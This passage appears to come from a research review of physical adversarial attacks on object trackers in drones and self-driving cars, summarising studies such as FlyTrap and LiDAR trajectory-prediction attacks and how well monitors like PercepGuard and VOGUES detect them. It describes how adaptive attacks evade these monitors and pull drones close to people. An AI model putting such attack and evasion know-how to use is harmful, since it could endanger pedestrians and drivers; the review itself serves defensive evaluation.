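The controls make these demonstrations more convincing. The tracker kept the same identity throughout when the person was partly covered by a board of the same size that was plain white, plain black or printed with an ordinary photograph. The identity changes therefore came from the pattern, not from covering part of the body. But Long and colleagues give no success rates for the physical tests and did not test any defence.

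Each patch worked over a stretch of less than 3 m, and none worked beyond 4.1 m, although the tests went out to 10 m. The angle to the camera generally had to stay within about 15 degrees. A pedestrian takes about two seconds to walk 3 m, so a camera above a doorway is a more plausible target than a camera on a passing car.

The numerical results come only from edited video, where the team attacked half of the boxes in each dataset. Their main score divides the average fall in MOTA and IDF1 by the share of boxes attacked, which here doubles the fall. The reported score of 94.6 for ByteTrack on MOT17 therefore means a fall of about 47 points. MOT17 also supplied some of the video used to design the patch. The fall was about 29 points on MOT20 and about 32 on driving video.

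### Drones that follow a person

Some consumer drones follow a person by keeping the person's bounding box at a constant size in the image. Apparent width is inversely proportional to distance, so if the tracker reports a box half as wide as it should be, a drone 12 m away flies in to 6 m to restore the size. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) produced this error with printed umbrellas. It attacked single-object trackers, which look for one chosen person in each new frame and don't need a separate detector.

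The trials used three commercial drones, each flown ten times, without access to the drones' software. The table gives the number of flights in which the drone came within each distance of the person.

| Drone | Starting distance | Within 9 m | Within 6 m | Within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Starts closer | Starts closer | 6 of 10 |
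| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Starts closer | Starts closer | 8 of 10 |

These flights are the best evidence that such attacks affect products people can buy, but six successes in ten flights are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 26 to 88 percent. Xie and colleagues suspect that the two lighter drones lack a check on the tracker's state that the Mini 4 Pro has, but they could not inspect the software.

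Only one of the team's umbrella designs worked on the commercial drones. The failure of the others suggests that an umbrella alone doesn't cause the effect. But the successful pattern looked like a standing person, and the team reports no flights with an ordinary photograph of a person on the umbrella. In their recorded video, such photographs scored 36.0 percent on average against four trackers, while patterns of the successful type scored 33.9 percent. A plain photograph might have fooled the drones just as well. If so, the attack would have more to do with the tracker mistaking a picture of a person for its target than with a flaw in how neural networks recognise fine patterns.

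The team also reports a 100 percent success rate against a drone it built itself, using full knowledge of the tracker. An experimenter carried the drone towards the umbrella instead of flying it, starting from seven distances between 6 and 12 m and stopping when the shrunken box had regained its original size. Two of the six umbrella designs brought the drone within 0.5 m every time, and the other four never did. The 100 percent figures for coming within 9 m are less informative, because several of the starting points were already that close. Because the drone was carried, the trials also did not test the effects of its speed, its braking or any safety check in its flight controller.

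### Monitors against an adaptive attack

None of the flights included a monitor. Xie and colleagues tested two monitors, PercepGuard and VOGUES, on recorded drone video with the umbrella patterns added digitally. PercepGuard classifies an object from the movement of its bounding box, and VOGUES checks that a person's body parts are where the track is. The table gives alarm rates averaged over four trackers. The adaptive attack had a version designed for each monitor.

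| Monitor | No attack | Ordinary umbrella | Basic attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard | 0.7% | Not given | 60.7% | 2.8% |
| VOGUES | 3.7% | 66.3% | 88.8% | 52.4% |

PercepGuard was almost useless against the adaptive attack. With one tracker, its alarm rate was slightly lower under attack (2.2 percent) than without an attack (2.6 percent).

This looks very different from the tests by PercepGuard's designers, in which it caught most adaptive attacks that used small patches. The attacker's goal probably explains the difference. In those tests, the attacker had to make a car's box move like a person's. Here the tracked object is a person and remains one, so a monitor that looks for a mismatch between class and movement has little to detect.

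VOGUES still raised an alarm about half the time under the adaptive attack, 14 times as often as on ordinary video. This result is harder to interpret because VOGUES raised even more alarms for a harmless umbrella, so an alarm doesn't distinguish the two. Xie and colleagues argue that a monitor shouldn't raise an alarm for umbrellas, because the tracker usually keeps working when someone opens one. A drone could also respond to the alarm by not flying closer, which would be safe in both cases but a nuisance when the cause was an umbrella.

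The VOGUES figures deserve some caution. Xie and colleagues adapted the system from tracking many objects to tracking one, and had to train their own version of the network that checks the movement of body parts because the original was not public. A version tuned by the original designers might do better.

Designing the attack to evade the monitors weakened it only slightly. Against the newest of the four trackers, the attack's score fell from 78.7 to 76.8 percent when it was designed to evade PercepGuard, and to 69.4 percent when it was designed to evade VOGUES. Against another tracker, the score rose. But in the AdROD tests, trying to lower the uncertainty score made the attack weaker. A defender therefore can't assume that evading a monitor always weakens an attack.

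A third monitor, VisionGuard, compares a drone's motion with a forecast. Xie and colleagues tested it in a flight simulator, on sequences of about 13 seconds. VisionGuard missed the attack at every threshold they tried, including thresholds that caused false alarms during normal tracking. They used only one attacked sequence, so the test does not measure how often VisionGuard misses attacks.

### A parked car that seems to pull out

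Lou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving*, studied how detection errors affect trajectory prediction and planning. Objects near a parked car made a LiDAR detector output slightly inaccurate bounding boxes for it. The driving software then predicted that the parked car would move into the road, and planned to brake, accelerate or change lanes.

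The driving study tested defences on 400 attacked scenes, made from 100 scenes in the nuScenes dataset at four simulated speeds each. PercepGuard flagged four of the 400, or 1 percent. Its designers had measured a false alarm rate of 5 percent on other driving video, so this is no better than chance. As in the drone study, the attack did not change the object's class. Both studies found that PercepGuard offers no protection against an attack that only misplaces the box around a car or person.

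Lou and colleagues also tried a check of their own, based on the fact that a car can't turn on the spot. Between two frames, its heading can change by at most

$$\Delta h_{\max} = \frac{v\,\Delta t\,\tan\theta_{\max}}{L_w}$$

where $v$ is the car's speed, $\Delta t$ the time between frames, $\theta_{\max}$ the largest steering angle and $L_w$ the wheelbase. They flagged a scene if the heading changed by more than this in at least two frames, and then replaced the suspect values with predicted ones.

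| Defence | Predicted collisions, share of scenes |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Retraining the predictor on attacked data | 35% |
| Heading check | 25% |
| Dropout in the detector, five passes | 18% |

The heading check flagged 178 of the 400 scenes. The paper reports no false alarm rate for it, and I expect false alarms on parked cars. With the paper's settings and half a second between frames, the check allows a car moving at 1 m/s to turn by up to 18 degrees, but allows only 1.8 degrees if the tracker estimates the car's speed at 0.1 m/s. Ordinary detector noise could easily shift the measured heading by more than that. Dropout reduced predicted collisions the most, but it requires several passes through the detector. None of these tests used an adaptive attack.

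Separate trials with a real test car, at 5 and 10 km/h, tested no defences. The attack changed the planned path by more than a metre in 18 of 20 runs, while the same objects in random positions did so in none of ten runs. When the car drove a metre to the left or right of the expected line, the attack succeeded in only five of ten runs. The car recorded data as it drove past, and the team ran the driving software on the recordings afterwards, so the car did not react to anything during the runs.

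The table separates what each study tested physically from what it tested on recordings or in simulation.

| Test | Setting | Monitor or other defence |
|---|---|---|
| Patches on pedestrians | Printed boards, filmed | None |
| PercepGuard and VOGUES on drone trackers | Recorded video, patterns added digitally | Yes |
| VisionGuard | Flight simulator | Yes |
| Self-built drone | Printed umbrella, drone carried by hand | None |
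| Three commercial drones | 30 real flights | None added |
| Attacked nuScenes scenes | Recorded driving, objects added digitally | Yes |
| Test car passing a parked car | Real drives, decisions computed afterwards | None |

The monitors' own designers ran the physical tests of PercepGuard and VOGUES described earlier, which used a screen and projectors. None of the three newer studies tested a clipped filter or a variable $R$.

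### What two reviews of the literature count

Two systematic reviews show how typical these gaps are. *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) covers 121 papers on self-driving cars, ground robots and drones. The April 2026 review by Khan and colleagues covers 48 studies, all on road vehicles. The reviews share some papers, so their counts can't be added together.

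| | Zhang and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Publication years | 2015–2025 | 2019–2025 |
| Unit counted | 34 categories of attack | 48 papers |
| Camera | 12 | 17 |
| LiDAR | 6 | 17 |
| Radar | 2 | 7 |
| Other | 2 satellite navigation, 3 sound or electromagnetic interference, 9 physical objects or driving behaviour | 7 fusion of several sensors |

Only one of the 34 categories is about misleading an object tracker, and Zhang and colleagues list three papers under it. They sort defences into seven categories, including sensor fusion, consistency checks and cooperation between vehicles. Neither uncertainty monitoring nor changes to the tracking filter has a category of its own.

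Of the 48 papers Khan and colleagues reviewed, 41 cover attacks on the sensor's input, seven cover attacks on the processing and six cover attacks on the fusion step, with some papers in more than one group. About half used KITTI or a version of it, and only two list a dataset made solely for tracking. Khan and colleagues object that the field relies on a few datasets with too little variety in places, weather and roads. Only 15 of the papers include real-world tests, a shortage they attribute partly to the cost of closed tracks, safety drivers and instrumented cars.

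There is even less evidence about sensor fusion. The larger review includes 59 attacks on detection or localisation, only four of which were tested against a system that fused several sensors. An attack that removes a car from the LiDAR data may achieve nothing if the camera still detects the car, so many published success rates could be too high for a vehicle with both sensors. Khan and colleagues note that papers often recommend fusion as a defence without testing whether it would stop the attack they have just demonstrated.

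Attackers in these papers also tend to know a great deal about the system they target. Black-box attacks are mostly confined to cameras, while work on LiDAR and radar usually assumes full knowledge of the system. According to Zhang and colleagues, black-box versions are usually weaker. *FlyTrap* fits this pattern, since only one umbrella design worked on the commercial drones. White-box tests still help defenders see what a well-informed attacker could do, but they don't measure how often attackers would succeed in practice.

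Zhang and colleagues argue that an attack on tracking must cause errors that persist over consecutive frames, because filters correct brief ones. A hijack needs errors in only two or three consecutive frames, but a printed object has to displace the box in the right direction in each one while the object's distance and angle change. Zhang and colleagues add that a tracker can help the attacker by joining intermittent false detections into one continuous track.

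### No published attack on a deployed tracker

There appears to be no published record of anyone outside a research team attacking a deployed tracker in this way. The nearest evidence is the researchers' 30 test flights with commercial drones. Xie and colleagues say they reported the weakness to the manufacturers before publishing.

Khan and colleagues cite 617 crashes of autonomous vehicles reported to the US road safety regulator between July 2021 and May 2024, but that figure includes crashes of every kind, with no separate count of those caused by attacks.

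The lack of reported incidents is only weak evidence that attacks don't happen. A three-frame hijack lasts a tenth of a second, and the sudden braking that follows would look like an ordinary false detection. Investigators could tell the difference only if the vehicle had kept the raw images and someone had a reason to examine them. It's also possible that nobody has tried, because there are much easier ways to make a car brake. Without field data we can't estimate how often attacks occur, so we can't work out what share of a monitor's alarms would be real.

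### False alarms over months of use

False alarm rates are easier to measure because no attack is needed, but the published rates come from very little video. Xie and colleagues ran PercepGuard and VOGUES on six of the 25 videos in their test set. The full set has 13,594 frames, about seven and a half minutes at 30 frames a second, so six videos of average length would last under two minutes. PercepGuard raised no false alarms with three of the four trackers, but zero alarms in two minutes is consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a true rate as high as about 90 an hour.

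Longer clips of the same scenes would add many frames but little variety, because the six videos show only two people in two places. Suppose a monitor fails whenever the sun is low and directly ahead, and this affects one recording in 50. Six recordings chosen at random would miss the problem 89 percent of the time, but a vehicle in daily use would encounter it within weeks.

If people carried umbrellas in only 5 percent of the footage, VOGUES's overall false alarm rate would rise from 3.7 to 6.8 percent. The team found this because it was studying umbrellas. Nobody knows how many other everyday objects would have the same effect.

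Months of operation also bring changes that no clip contains. Lenses get dirty and scratched, seasons change the background, and a software update can shift the detector's scores relative to a threshold set earlier. Khan and colleagues found no studies of gradual declines in performance.

The testing needed is extensive but feasible. To show with 95 percent confidence that a monitor raises fewer than one false alarm per 1,000 hours, a team would need about 3,000 hours of varied driving with no false alarms. A fleet of 100 vehicles driving ten hours a day would collect that in three days, though only for one season. A rate of one false alarm per 100 hours would be far better than any published for these monitors, but a fleet of 1,000 vehicles on the same schedule would still have about 100 false alarms a day.
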